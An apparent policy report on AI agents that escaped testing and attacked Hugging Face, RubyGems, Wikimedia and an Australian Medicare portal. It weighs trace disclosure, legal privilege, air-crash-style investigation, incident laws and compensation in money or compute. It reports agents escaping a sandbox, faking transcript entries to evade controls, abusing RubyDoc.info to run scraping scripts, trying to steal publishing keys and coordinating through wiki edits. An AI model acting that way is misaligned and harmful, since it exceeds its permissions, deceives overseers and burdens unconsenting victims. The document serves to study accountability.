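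Other companies mostly need to know whether the same agents visited them and whether they have the same weaknesses. They could check for visits with a short list of the accounts and addresses the agents used. For the weaknesses, they need the makers of the affected software to fix it. OpenAI told JFrog, whose software the agents used to escape, about the flaws they had exploited, and helped it test the repairs. Neither the list nor the repairs would require OpenAI to publish the traces.

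### What are the objections?

Releasing the traces could harm the victims again, because the traces contain Hugging Face's credentials and private data. The 1,300 transcripts, at several million tokens each, are far too long to redact by hand. Software could remove most of the sensitive material, but one missed password that still works might be enough for another intrusion.

The traces would also help attackers, since they show step by step how a group of agents broke into a well-defended company. This risk falls as companies repair the flaws the agents exploited. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details, and a developer could delay releasing the traces for the same reason. A delay would not reduce the risk from general methods, which would still work on other targets.

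Trade secrets are a stronger objection to publishing the records than to giving investigators access to them. A competitor could train its own models on the agents' raw reasoning, and when OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it cited competitive advantage as one reason for hiding that reasoning from users. This concern may justify the limit of 30 quotations in a public report, but it does not justify withholding anything from investigators who have promised confidentiality.

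Releasing forensic records also poses some risk to future tests. If OpenAI published transcripts that contain solutions to its cybersecurity evaluation, later models might learn the solutions from the internet, which would make their scores a less reliable measure of their abilities.

The objection that worries researchers most is that developers may investigate less honestly if they have to publish what they find. LASST's lawsuit relies on how soon OpenAI resumed its tests after taking a compromised tool offline. OpenAI had published both dates in its technical report a month before LASST sued. Other developers' lawyers will probably have noticed that plaintiffs can use what a developer publishes.

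Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt wrote that they knew they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this concern affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator who needs the developer's permission to return is not fully independent, however honest.

### How does legal privilege affect investigations?

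A company that discovers a breach often calls its lawyers first. In American law, attorney-client privilege lets the company withhold communications made to get legal advice, and the work product doctrine lets it withhold documents that it or its lawyers prepared because they expected litigation. If a law firm hires the forensic investigators, the company can argue that these rules also cover the investigators' findings.

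Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, limited their contact with the client's staff and restricted who inside the company could see their conclusions. Some lawyers told investigators not to write a report at all, which could leave the company without a written list of what to fix.

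Commissioning a forensic report through lawyers doesn't always protect it from disclosure in a lawsuit. In 2019 a hacker stole information about some 106 million people from the bank Capital One. The bank already had the security firm Mandiant on retainer. After the breach, the bank's law firm signed an agreement with Mandiant for essentially the same services, and Mandiant sent its report to the lawyers. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give the report to the customers who were suing it. The court found that the bank would have wanted a very similar report even without a lawsuit. The bank had first paid for the work from a business budget, and had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant.

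The ruling was reasonable, but its effect on incentives was unfortunate. Capital One lost protection partly because it had shared the report with people who could use it, so a cautious lawyer will advise the next client to share less.

OpenAI's technical report describes the security firm CrowdStrike's role in two ways that could matter under the *Capital One* ruling. One passage lists it among experts "retained to assist counsel", which supports a claim of confidentiality. In another, OpenAI says it engaged CrowdStrike to check key findings and help identify improvements to its technology and procedures. OpenAI would presumably have wanted that work even if nobody had threatened to sue.

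Privilege should not cover the traces themselves. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that privilege protects what a client tells a lawyer but not the underlying facts, and the agents' traces existed before any lawyer was involved. But OpenAI might be able to withhold expert analysis of the traces, which would hurt a victim that cannot afford to analyse billions of tokens itself.

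Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods propose keeping incident response work confidential whether or not a lawyer directs it. In return, the company would have to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. Its staff could then discuss what went wrong more freely, while plaintiffs and regulators would still get the facts.

### Could AI incidents be investigated like plane crashes?

Air accident investigation has kept learning separate from blame in much this way for decades. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, looks for the causes of a crash and recommends changes, but it cannot fine anyone. Federal law bars parties from using the Board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. An airline that helps explain a crash is therefore less likely to be helping plaintiffs build a case against it.

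Injured passengers and bereaved families can still sue, and they can use the factual findings of the Board's investigators and evidence from the airline. Other agencies, mainly the Federal Aviation Administration, handle punishment. The C8 panel, by contrast, was designed to settle legal claims.

The companies involved take part in the National Transportation Safety Board's investigations because they know their own products best. Boeing's engineers, for example, know more about a Boeing aircraft than anyone else. But the Board runs the investigation, and it does not let companies send lawyers as their representatives. In 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to investigative information after the company discussed an open case with reporters.

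OpenAI had much more control over the investigation of its agents. It set the dates that the researchers could examine, supplied the records and could redact the report. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called these terms "extremely restrictive" and blamed OpenAI rather than the researchers for them. The commenter wanted developers to offer the kind of access the NTSB gets, with editorial independence, or legislatures to require it after sufficiently serious incidents.

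The NTSB can subpoena evidence, but no US agency appears to have the same power and purpose for AI incidents. California's attorney general can issue subpoenas, but a company that receives one knows the attorney general may sue, as happened here.

The transcripts from OpenAI did not show when each action happened, and the company said it could not reconstruct this with the time and computing power available. The law requires airliners to carry flight recorders long before anything goes wrong. A similar rule for AI would require developers to record what their agents do, and when, in a place the agents cannot alter.

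The comparison with NTSB investigations has limits. A final NTSB report often takes one to two years, by which time the AI models involved would be obsolete. However, the NTSB usually publishes preliminary facts within about a month, and METR and Redwood published their report just four weeks after reaching an agreement with OpenAI. An airline's operations are also less secret than a frontier developer's training methods, so AI investigators would need stricter confidentiality rules.

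### What does the law already require?

Legislatures have started to require incident reports, but not much else. None of the rules described here would automatically give Hugging Face the traces.

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report must include the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies.

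It is unclear whether the Hugging Face attack qualifies. Most parts of the definition require death, injury or a catastrophe, and financial damage counts as a catastrophe only if it exceeds $1 billion. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The faked transcript entries might fit, although OpenAI could argue that small experiments during a test did not increase the risk enough. These reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot easily find out whether OpenAI filed one. The state is due to publish anonymised summaries from 2027.

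New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It largely follows California's law but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. It would not have applied to the July attack.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". This duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to fine these developers only on August 2, 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack. OpenAI also signed a voluntary code of practice that sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach.

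The AI Act generally exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so the company could argue that the Act did not cover them. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, someone who presents a plausible claim can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The directive applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses to comply, the court will presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

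That presumption is a clever way to discourage secrecy. It would not help Hugging Face, though, because the directive allows only individuals to claim and excludes damage to property or data used for business. An internal research model also may not count as a product on the market. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability law that would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems, but withdrew it in 2025.

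American courts already offer broader access to evidence than this. In a civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant records from the other, and a judge can restrict who sees them. Delangue asked publicly instead of suing, so for now he has given up the most reliable way for Hugging Face to get the traces. But a lawsuit could take years and might end in a settlement that keeps the records secret, as the settlement in Kentucky's case against Purdue did for a long time.

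### Who should see what?

| Who gets access | What they need | What they can get now | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The victim | Every record of what the agents did to its systems and data, within days | Whatever the developer offers, or more if the victim sues | Other people at risk learn nothing |
| Vetted investigators | All the traces, staff to interview, the models and information about their training | Access on the developer's terms | The developer chooses people it expects to be friendly |
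| The public | A full report soon, and redacted traces once companies have fixed the flaws | Official reports, plus whatever outsiders can find | Exposed credentials and help for attackers |

Giving a victim the forensic records of its own case costs the developer little and is hard to object to. The main practical difficulty is that one agent may have accessed several victims' systems, so the developer would have to separate their data. For example, sending Hugging Face a complete trace might reveal private information from another company's account.

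But victims should not control what the public learns. The records may show their own security mistakes, and they have the same reasons as the developer to keep mistakes quiet. Hugging Face's requests for redactions seem reasonable, and the dataset's creators praised its cooperation, but another company might ask for much more. An independent investigator could decide which details would endanger people and which would only be embarrassing.

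Investigators should get the widest access because they can learn the most from it and can be held to confidentiality rules. Someone other than the developer would need to appoint them and define their questions. Investigators should be able to decide for themselves what to redact, after hearing from the developer and the victims.

Public release would still serve a purpose. Unofficial investigators found the abandoned links and turned up a list that Hugging Face did not know about. Other outsiders might find errors in OpenAI's account or METR's if they could search the traces, much as independent researchers overturned the published account of a Paxil trial once they had the patients' records. A careful release a few months after an attack would keep most of that benefit, but Hugging Face needed its own records in July.

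## Should developers have to pay for defences?

Within a week of announcing the intrusion, Hugging Face learned that OpenAI's agents had attacked it. RubyGems, a free library of reusable code for the Ruby programming language, waited four months to find out who was responsible. By then it had cleaned up and repaired its systems without OpenAI's help. Other victims of OpenAI's agents include a charity, a government and a school teacher's website. Few of them have Hugging Face's audience or a $12.9 billion buyer, and they mostly lost the time of people who already had too much to do.

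### RubyGems

The nonprofit Ruby Central runs RubyGems with donations, a small staff and outside contributors. Programmers have downloaded code packages from RubyGems more than 278 billion times.

Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) report in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* that agents uploaded more than 2,000 packages to RubyGems on May 11 and 12, 2026. The agents did this to collect public information from the websites of London councils. Adlam explains the method in *RubyGems May Attack*. An agent published a package that contained a script, then asked a separate site, RubyDoc.info, to generate documentation for it. RubyDoc.info ran the script, which fetched pages from a council's website, and the results went back to RubyGems inside another package.

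RubyGems took the flood for a deliberate attack, closed new sign-ups for four days and removed more than 500 malicious packages. Existing users could still install and publish code, so the loss to the public was fairly small. The burden on the people who ran the service is harder to measure. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, quotes Maciej Mensfeld, a member of the security team, who wrote on May 12 that the team had "been on this for hours". Mensfeld works for the security company Mend. According to Mend's *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*, he found and fixed the flaw that let the agents open accounts in bulk, along with a related one, but the agents opened thousands more accounts before the repair went live. Mend sells security products, so it has a reason to advertise its part in the response. Still, it was unknowingly paying someone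 to clean up after OpenAI's agents.

The agents also tried to steal the keys that RubyGems users need to publish code. RubyGems fixed the underlying flaw on July 9 and cancelled older keys. It found no evidence that the attempts had succeeded.

OpenAI confirmed its agents' involvement only after Kitts and colleagues published their findings on September 11. *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that OpenAI described the agents' work as "benign tasks". That may fairly describe what the agents were asked to do, but not how they did it. Kitts and colleagues understood from people in the Ruby community that OpenAI had never told RubyGems it was responsible. Willison points out that OpenAI either still could not find the attack in its own logs, two months after Hugging Face, or knew and kept quiet. RubyGems could not have traced the attack to OpenAI by itself,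 because its evidence did not show who wrote the packages. OpenAI does not appear to have offered RubyGems money, help or an apology.

### Wikimedia and Australia

The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, looked for OpenAI's agents after reading about other victims. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reported on October 5 that the charity found the agents had tried to misuse a citation tool and a shared notepad to fetch data from other sites. The agents had also made millions of automated requests. Wikimedia found no evidence that they stole anything or used its sites to coordinate.

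The requests may have contributed to a partial outage in May of Wikidata, the database of facts behind Wikipedia. Half of outside queries timed out and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026). Wikipedia's donors bear the cost, as Novaknown's headline says, but Wikimedia has not shown that the agents caused the outage. It complained mainly about the effort of finding out what had happened. OpenAI did not respond to Greig's questions.

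Smaller sites could hardly have carried out that kind of investigation. Fortune (2026) described a chemistry wiki, built by a high school teacher, where agents made nearly 30 edits between May and July to leave links for one another.

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI apologised. There appears to be no public estimate of what the breach cost the government, and no report of a payment.

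One apology is limited evidence, but a government, unlike the maintainers of a Ruby library, can pass laws that hurt OpenAI. If remedies depend on what victims can bargain for, those with the least money will probably get the least help.

### Why is shared software so badly defended?

Suppose a flaw in a free software package costs $200,000 to find and repair, and 10,000 companies would each gain $100 from the repair. The repair is worth $1 million in total, but no single company would pay $200,000 to gain $100. Each would also prefer to wait for others to pay, because it gets the repaired package either way. Economists call such a repair a public good, because one company's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else and nobody can easily exclude those who didn't pay.

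In *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), the economist Hal Varian modelled systems whose security depends on everyone's total effort. In the simplest version, the party that gains most relative to its costs does all the work, and everyone else does none. Open-source software is somewhat similar. A few large companies, such as the online shopping company Shopify, help pay for Ruby's shared services, while far more businesses use them for free.

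The best-known example of the problem is OpenSSL, free software that encrypted much of the world's internet traffic. In 2014 researchers found a flaw in it, Heartbleed, that let attackers read passwords and other secrets from servers' memory. The project had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer. Heartbleed persuaded technology companies to pledge nearly $4 million over three years to support OpenSSL and similar projects, which they could have afforded to do earlier.

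AI has made the shortage worse. In an October interview, Sam Altman predicted "many more serious vulnerabilities than we expect", because people are only starting to use capable models to examine old code (Cheeky Pint, 2026, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*). He agreed with his host, John Collison, that the lasting answer is to redesign systems, not just patch them. Redesigning them would cost much more than a few million dollars.

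### Should those who create the risk pay?

The argument for charging developers is the one behind most pollution law. A developer that tests hacking agents benefits from the test, while strangers bear some of the risk. Making the developer pay encourages it to take more care, and it can prevent the harm much more easily than the strangers can. For example, OpenAI could secure one test environment more cheaply than thousands of small websites could each defend themselves against its agents.

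Developers also chose to create some of this risk. Collison asked Altman whether training models specifically for cyber work had been a mistake, since their skill had not simply emerged. Altman conceded that the public could reasonably ask "who asked for this?" and that the industry had explained the benefits poorly.

Earlier that month, Greig reported, Altman had told Politico that people should tolerate "some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers. He may be right that the benefits outweigh the harms, but that would only justify allowing the technology, not making RubyGems pay for the harms. If the benefits are that large, developers can afford to compensate the people who are harmed.

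There are three objections that I'd expect a developer's lawyers to raise, and none of them is silly.

Other people share the blame with developers. The agents could flood RubyGems partly because of a flaw in how it handled new accounts, and they reached Hugging Face through a sandbox that someone else had left open. Criminals, moreover, carry out most attacks on shared software. Mend notes that in the same week as the RubyGems flood, a separate group compromised 172 packages on the equivalent libraries for JavaScript and Python. Courts can divide damages among those to blame, but dividing the cost of defending everybody is harder because most of the attackers will never appear in court.

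The link between a general defence and any one incident is also weak. A year before the RubyGems flood, spammers opened more than 250 accounts on Python's package library and published over 1,500 projects there, according to PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025). A library like this would need limits on new accounts even if OpenAI did not exist. RubyGems kept sign-ups closed while it tightened those limits and added a firewall, as SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* reported. OpenAI could fairly be asked to pay for doing that work in a hurry, but it has a decent argument that RubyGems would have needed the firewall eventually.

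Finally, if every frontier developer adds to the danger, a levy on all of them may fit better than a remedy against the one that got caught. The United States used a tax of a few cents a barrel of oil to build up the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which pays for clean-up when nobody knows who spilled the oil or the spiller won't pay. The government can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. A similar fund could have paid RubyGems in May and sought repayment from OpenAI in September.

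One weakness of a levy is that a careful developer pays as much as a careless one. The levy could instead charge more to developers with a record of harm, as insurers do with customers who have had accidents. A legislature would also have to pass it. A levy and a remedy can be used together, though, with the levy paying for defences that everyone needs anyway and the remedy paying for repairs that one developer's agents made necessary.

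### How much would a developer owe?

Trustees for an oil spill can work out how many acres of new marsh make up for each damaged acre. For RubyGems, the obvious unit of compensation is an hour of time from a maintainer, someone who looks after a piece of open-source software.

RubyGems has published no count of the hours it lost, so these numbers are made up. Suppose five people worked ten hours a day for the four days that sign-ups were closed, and the team later spent another 200 hours on repairs and on the September investigation. That makes 400 hours. If the developer supplies engineers who don't know the code, an hour of their time might be worth 60% of a regular maintainer's. The developer would then owe 400 ÷ 0.6, or about 667 hours, which would cost about $67,000 at $100 an hour.

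At that rate, $100 million would pay for a million hours of work, or 500 people working for a year. *Ruby Central's Destructive Legacy* (Arko, 2026) reports that Ruby Central's whole open-source team in early 2025 was three full-time and seven part-time developers. Equivalence can justify paying for several months of one developer's work, but nothing close to the sum Delangue asked for, even if the guesses above are too low by a factor of ten.

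Hours of work also vary more than acres do. The person who wrote the account system may fix it in an afternoon, while a newcomer needs a week and some of that person's time to answer questions. For a very small team, 667 hours of unfamiliar help might be a burden.

Counting vulnerabilities fixed avoids that problem but creates a worse one. As far as is known, the agents exploited or tried to exploit perhaps three flaws at RubyGems. A developer could offer to find three more, which its models might do within hours. But the ability to find flaws is no longer scarce. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for bug reports in January 2026 because so many of the reports were worthless and AI-written. A sensible unit would have to be a repair that the maintainers have accepted and released, weighted by how dangerous the flaw was. Even then, people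 disagree about how dangerous flaws are, and a developer credited for each repair would look for easy ones.

A court could instead charge a developer for its share of the threat. Say it costs $2 million a year to defend a library that receives 20,000 malicious packages a year from everyone else. The developer's share depends on how many its agents uploaded, and for RubyGems the published counts differ enormously:

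| Count of packages | Basis | Developer's share of the threat | Amount owed for the year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | What RubyGems said it removed (it gave "more than 500") | 2.4% | $49,000 |
| 2,000 | Kitts and colleagues' count for May 11 and 12 (they gave "over 2,000") | 9.1% | $182,000 |
| 20,000 | A low reading of Mend's "tens of thousands" | 50% | $1 million |

The $2 million and the 20,000 are invented, but the twentyfold spread in the last column comes mostly from real disagreement about what happened. Even an agreed count of packages would be a poor guide to the harm, since one package that steals passwords does more harm than a thousand empty ones.

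Equivalence seems useful for compensating a particular victim for their time. For anything larger, deciding how much protection the public needs and who should pay for it is more a political decision than a calculation.

### What do developers already pay for?

Frontier developers already spend money on other people's security, without any court order.

| Programme | Sum announced | Reported results |
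| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Project Glasswing, April 2026 | Up to $100 million in credits for its Claude Mythos Preview model, plus $4 million in cash for open-source security groups | Thousands of serious flaws found, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years |
| OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program, from June 2023 | $1 million at first | 28 research projects funded by March 2025, from more than 1,000 applications |
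| OpenAI's credits for cyber defence, February 2026 | $10 million in credits | None that can be separated from its other security work |
| OpenAI Foundation, October 2025 | $25 billion over an unspecified period, shared between health and "AI resilience" | Too early to judge for cyber defence |

Glasswing has the most impressive results. Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, before releasing anything similar to the public. But when Anthropic announced the project, software makers had repaired fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found, partly because Anthropic had only just begun to report them and partly because there are too few maintainers. Only 4% of the money was cash that could pay maintainers.

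The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has by far the largest budget. It compared the AI resilience it wants to fund with the cybersecurity industry that grew up around the internet. In March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion across all its causes over the following year. Cyber defence would get only part of the money for one of those causes.

These programmes have probably done more for shared software than any lawsuit over AI so far. But developers choose who benefits and can end the programmes whenever they like. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, had no obligation to help RubyGems.

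### Should voluntary spending count towards a remedy?

Money that a developer promised before an incident should not count as a remedy for it, for the same reason that T-Mobile's existing security budget was a poor substitute for compensation. Anthropic announced Glasswing in April 2026. In July it disclosed that its own model had escaped testing and breached three companies, and in September it reported a fourth such incident. What Anthropic had already promised to others through Glasswing does not compensate the victims of those incidents.

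If grants from the OpenAI Foundation reduced what OpenAI owed, a charity would be paying a company's debts with money meant for the public. OpenAI's other shareholders would also avoid paying their part.

Refusing all credit might also lead a developer that expects to be sued to hold back its donations until it can trade them for a smaller penalty. One compromise is to let a good record reduce the penalty but never the compensation. Federal sentencing guidelines do something similar for companies that had a serious compliance programme before the offence. Spending that starts after an incident could count in full if it is new, deals with what the agents exposed, and comes after victims have been paid. OpenAI could have met these conditions in September by paying for RubyGems' repairs.

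### Who would control the money?

In American class actions, when a settlement fund is too small to divide among millions of people, a court may approve a payment to an outside organisation whose work should benefit them. Lawyers call this *cy pres*, from a French phrase meaning "as near as possible". Such payments have been made for decades, and judges are wary of them because of their record.

In 2007 Facebook launched Beacon, which showed people's friends what they had bought or rented on other websites. One user, Sean Lane, bought a diamond ring as a surprise for his wife, and Beacon showed her the purchase. Lane and others sued on behalf of about 3.6 million people. Facebook agreed to close Beacon and pay $9.5 million. About $3 million went to the lawyers, the named plaintiffs and expenses. The remaining $6.5 million or so was used to set up a new privacy organisation, the Digital Trust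 Foundation, and the rest of the 3.6 million people received no money.

Facebook's director of public policy was one of the foundation's three directors. A federal appeals court approved the deal in 2012 by two votes to one, reasoning that a settlement is a compromise and that a defendant may want some say in how its money is used. That argument is weak when the foundation exists to protect people from companies like the defendant. BP, by contrast, had no seat on the board that ran its research programme.

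The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, *Marek v. Lane*, in 2013. Chief Justice John Roberts agreed with that decision but wrote separately about "fundamental concerns" with such payments. He asked when courts should allow them at all, whether a settlement may create a new organisation, and how closely a recipient's goals must match the interests of the people harmed. He also noted that Facebook could still bring back something like Beacon under another name.

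In *Frank v. Gaos*, the US Supreme Court considered a settlement in which Google paid $8.5 million for passing people's search terms to the websites they visited. More than $5 million was to go to six organisations and more than $2 million to the lawyers. Three of the six organisations were at universities the lawyers had attended. The estimated 129 million people affected would get no money, supposedly because each share would be about 4 cents.

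In 2019 the justices sent the case back without ruling on the payments, because the lower courts had not properly checked whether anyone had suffered a real enough injury to sue. Justice Clarence Thomas would have rejected the settlement because, in his view, paying somebody else gave the people affected no relief. The parties then negotiated a new $23 million settlement that did pay the people affected, at an estimated $7.70 per claim. The earlier figure of 4 cents was based on all 129 million people filing claims, but most people never file one.

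The law is still unsettled. In 2021 the appeals court that had approved the Beacon deal also approved a $13 million Google settlement that sent most of the money to privacy groups.

A defence fund for AI incidents would have one advantage over the remedies in these cases. A repaired software package protects everyone who uses it, whereas it is hard to say how a privacy institute helped someone whose searches Google had leaked. Under *Frank*, however, people who were exposed to an attack but not harmed by it probably could not sue in federal court. Class counsel therefore could not negotiate a settlement for them, and they would depend on a state attorney general or a levy.

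Even choosing an honest recipient can be difficult. Ruby Central, the obvious candidate to receive money for defending RubyGems, is in a dispute over control of the project. Arko, a contributor it used to pay, accuses it of seizing control in 2025 and locking out the team that had maintained RubyGems for over a decade. Arko is a party to the dispute, and Ruby Central would give a different account. A judge who ordered a developer to fund Ruby's defences would still have to decide which side gets the money, and should not rely on the developer's lawyers for the answer.

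## Should developers pay in computing power?

Delangue asked OpenAI for computing power rather than payments to software maintainers. On the rough estimates below, $100 million worth of computing power could cost the company anything from about $1 million to more than $300 million, depending on what it supplied and how busy its machines were.

### What kind of computing power?

"Compute" can mean time on processors, usually Nvidia chips in a data centre, which customers rent by the hour and use as they like. It can also mean credits for a developer's models, which customers must use under the developer's rules. Or it can mean access to models that the developer doesn't offer to the general public, as in Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

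A defender with rented processors can run an open model without a provider's guardrails and without showing its logs to an AI company. It can also train its own software to recognise an intruding agent. Credits for a provider's model usually buy access to a more capable model and spare the defender from managing machines, but the provider's systems may refuse the work, as commercial providers' systems did when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack.

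Money alone can't buy access to restricted models. OpenAI offers some of these models through Daybreak, a programme for defenders it has approved. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), the Daybreak Blue level uses the company's mainline models for common defensive work, and the Daybreak Red level gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive tasks.

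Delangue seems to have wanted both processors and credits. TechSpot understood him to be asking for access to the infrastructure that runs OpenAI's models, which suggests processors, but he also wanted people to use the best closed models, which would require credits. He did not say publicly how to divide the $100 million. OpenAI may know more, because he had met its executives and made the requests to them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026).

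### What would $100 million buy?

Rental prices vary by chip and by measurement method. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two October prices for the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives late November prices for two newer chips.

| Chip and price | Price per hour | Hours for $100 million | Chips running for a year |
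| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100, actual transactions | $2.74 | 36.5 million | 4,170 |
| H100, advertised rates | $3.53 | 28.3 million | 3,230 |
| B200, implied price | $9.52 | 10.5 million | 1,200 |
| B300, implied price | $10.85 | 9.2 million | 1,050 |

For comparison, Isambard-AI, Britain's largest AI supercomputer when it opened in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips of roughly the H100's generation. Delangue was asking for a little less computing power than that for one year.

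A settlement has to specify which prices it uses to value computing power, as the first two rows show. If OpenAI supplied $100 million of H100 time, valued at advertised rates, a defender could get the same hours for about $78 million at the prices customers actually paid.

Prices also change quickly. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that renting a B200 cost $6.75 an hour in early September. At that price, $100 million would have bought 14.8 million hours. Part of the difference from November may come from how each source measures prices. Still, promising a fixed number of hours rather than a dollar amount would protect defenders from rising rents.

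Credits are harder to convert into anything physical, but they can be compared with the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, which used about $400,000 worth. At that rate, $100 million in credits would pay for the analysis in 250 such investigations.

### What would it cost OpenAI?

Renting out chips is much less profitable than selling access to models. In October 2025 the news site The Information reported that Oracle had recently made a gross profit of about 14 cents on each dollar of revenue from renting Nvidia chips to AI companies. Supplying $100 million of processor time would therefore have cost Oracle about $86 million. OpenAI has rented most of its machines from companies such as Oracle and Microsoft, so its cost would probably be nearer $100 million, less any bulk discount.

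That December, The Information reported that OpenAI kept about 70% of its revenue from paying users after covering the computing power needed to serve them. At that margin, $100 million of credits would cost OpenAI about $30 million, the same as the *c* of 0.3 in the earlier example. The margin excludes training costs, but OpenAI has already paid those. Both reports are about a year old, and chip rents have changed since, so these figures are only rough guides.

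If the machines would otherwise sit idle, the extra cost of running them is little more than the electricity. Suppose an H100 uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, and power costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. An hour then costs about 11 cents, while the rental price is $2.74, so $100 million of processor time would cost about $4 million. Credits with a face value of $100 million would use only $30 million worth of processor time and cost about $1 million.

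If OpenAI's machines are fully booked, it can't sell the hours it gives a defender. Credits worth $100 million could cost it up to $100 million in lost sales. Processor time worth the same amount could cost even more, because at a 70% margin, chips that rent for $100 million can serve about $333 million of model use. OpenAI would lose that revenue if it couldn't find replacement chips.

| What OpenAI supplies | Machines idle | Reported margins | Machines sold out |
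| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 million of processor time | $4 million | $86 million to $100 million | $100 million to $333 million |
| $100 million of credits for its models | $1 million | $30 million | Up to $100 million |

The market in late 2026 looks closer to the table's last column than to its first. The cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from October 1, according to Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*. Rental prices for the H100, an older chip that would normally get cheaper, rose 22% in the month to early September, which 정 attributed to a shortage of newer chips.

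Even a busy developer may have spare capacity at night. OpenAI has long charged half price for jobs that can wait up to a day. Defenders could use that capacity to scan old code for flaws, but investigating an intruder who is still in their systems can't wait.

Developers can supply credits below the market price, but often can't do the same with processor time. They are least able to beat the market price during a shortage, which is also when defenders may value a guaranteed supply most, because they might not be able to rent chips at short notice.

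### Are defenders short of computing power?

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar argument to Delangue's around the same time. In Fortune's *OpenAI president says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), he asked whether defenders could use "10 times as much compute defending" as attackers use attacking. Defenders need more computing power because they must check every part of a system, while an attacker needs to find only one way in. Volunteers who maintain free software can rarely pay for that much computing power.

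On September 3, OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access, training and technical help to other defenders, ten times what Delangue had requested less than six weeks earlier. It wants recipients to use the support within six months. Water utilities, grid operators, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers can all apply, so RubyGems could too. OpenAI does not mention Hugging Face in the announcement. The programme can hardly be called a remedy for the July attack, but the size of Delangue's request probably wasn't what deterred the company.

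The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* makes several good criticisms. OpenAI has given no list price to compare the discount with, so nobody outside the company can tell what the $1 billion is worth. The programme also gives OpenAI's models a foothold in essential services. And however good the software is at finding flaws, it won't give a rural water authority with two engineers any more staff.

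The last criticism also applies to Delangue's request, because software makers already can't repair flaws as fast as AI models find them. About 2,000 organisations and workspaces use Daybreak. If the $1 billion were split equally among them alone, each would have $500,000 to use in six months, far more than a small utility could sensibly spend on code review. More computing power would help most where people already have a plan for it, such as analysing an attack or testing repairs. It would help least where repairs are delayed because maintainers are overworked.

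A defender who uses credits to examine a weak system also shows the supplier where the weaknesses are. Under its standard business terms, OpenAI does not train on customers' data by default, but it still receives that information. After July, some victims might reasonably prefer to share it with a different company.

### Microsoft's offer to poor schools

In 2002, a judge considered a similar bargain, in which Microsoft offered to settle more than 100 private lawsuits by equipping about 14,000 of the poorest schools in the United States. The lawsuits accused Microsoft of using its dominance to overcharge for Windows and other software. Under Microsoft's *Settlement Agreement* (2001), most people and companies in the country that had acquired a licence since 1985 would have given up their claims, while the schools received the benefit.

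Microsoft's final offer was up to $400 million for a foundation to distribute, $80 million for refurbishing used computers, and up to $1 billion of software, valued at the discounted price schools normally paid (Trotter, 2002, *Microsoft's Technology-Giveaway Plan Rejected*). The software was the largest part of the offer and the cheapest to supply, because another copy of Windows costs Microsoft almost nothing to make.

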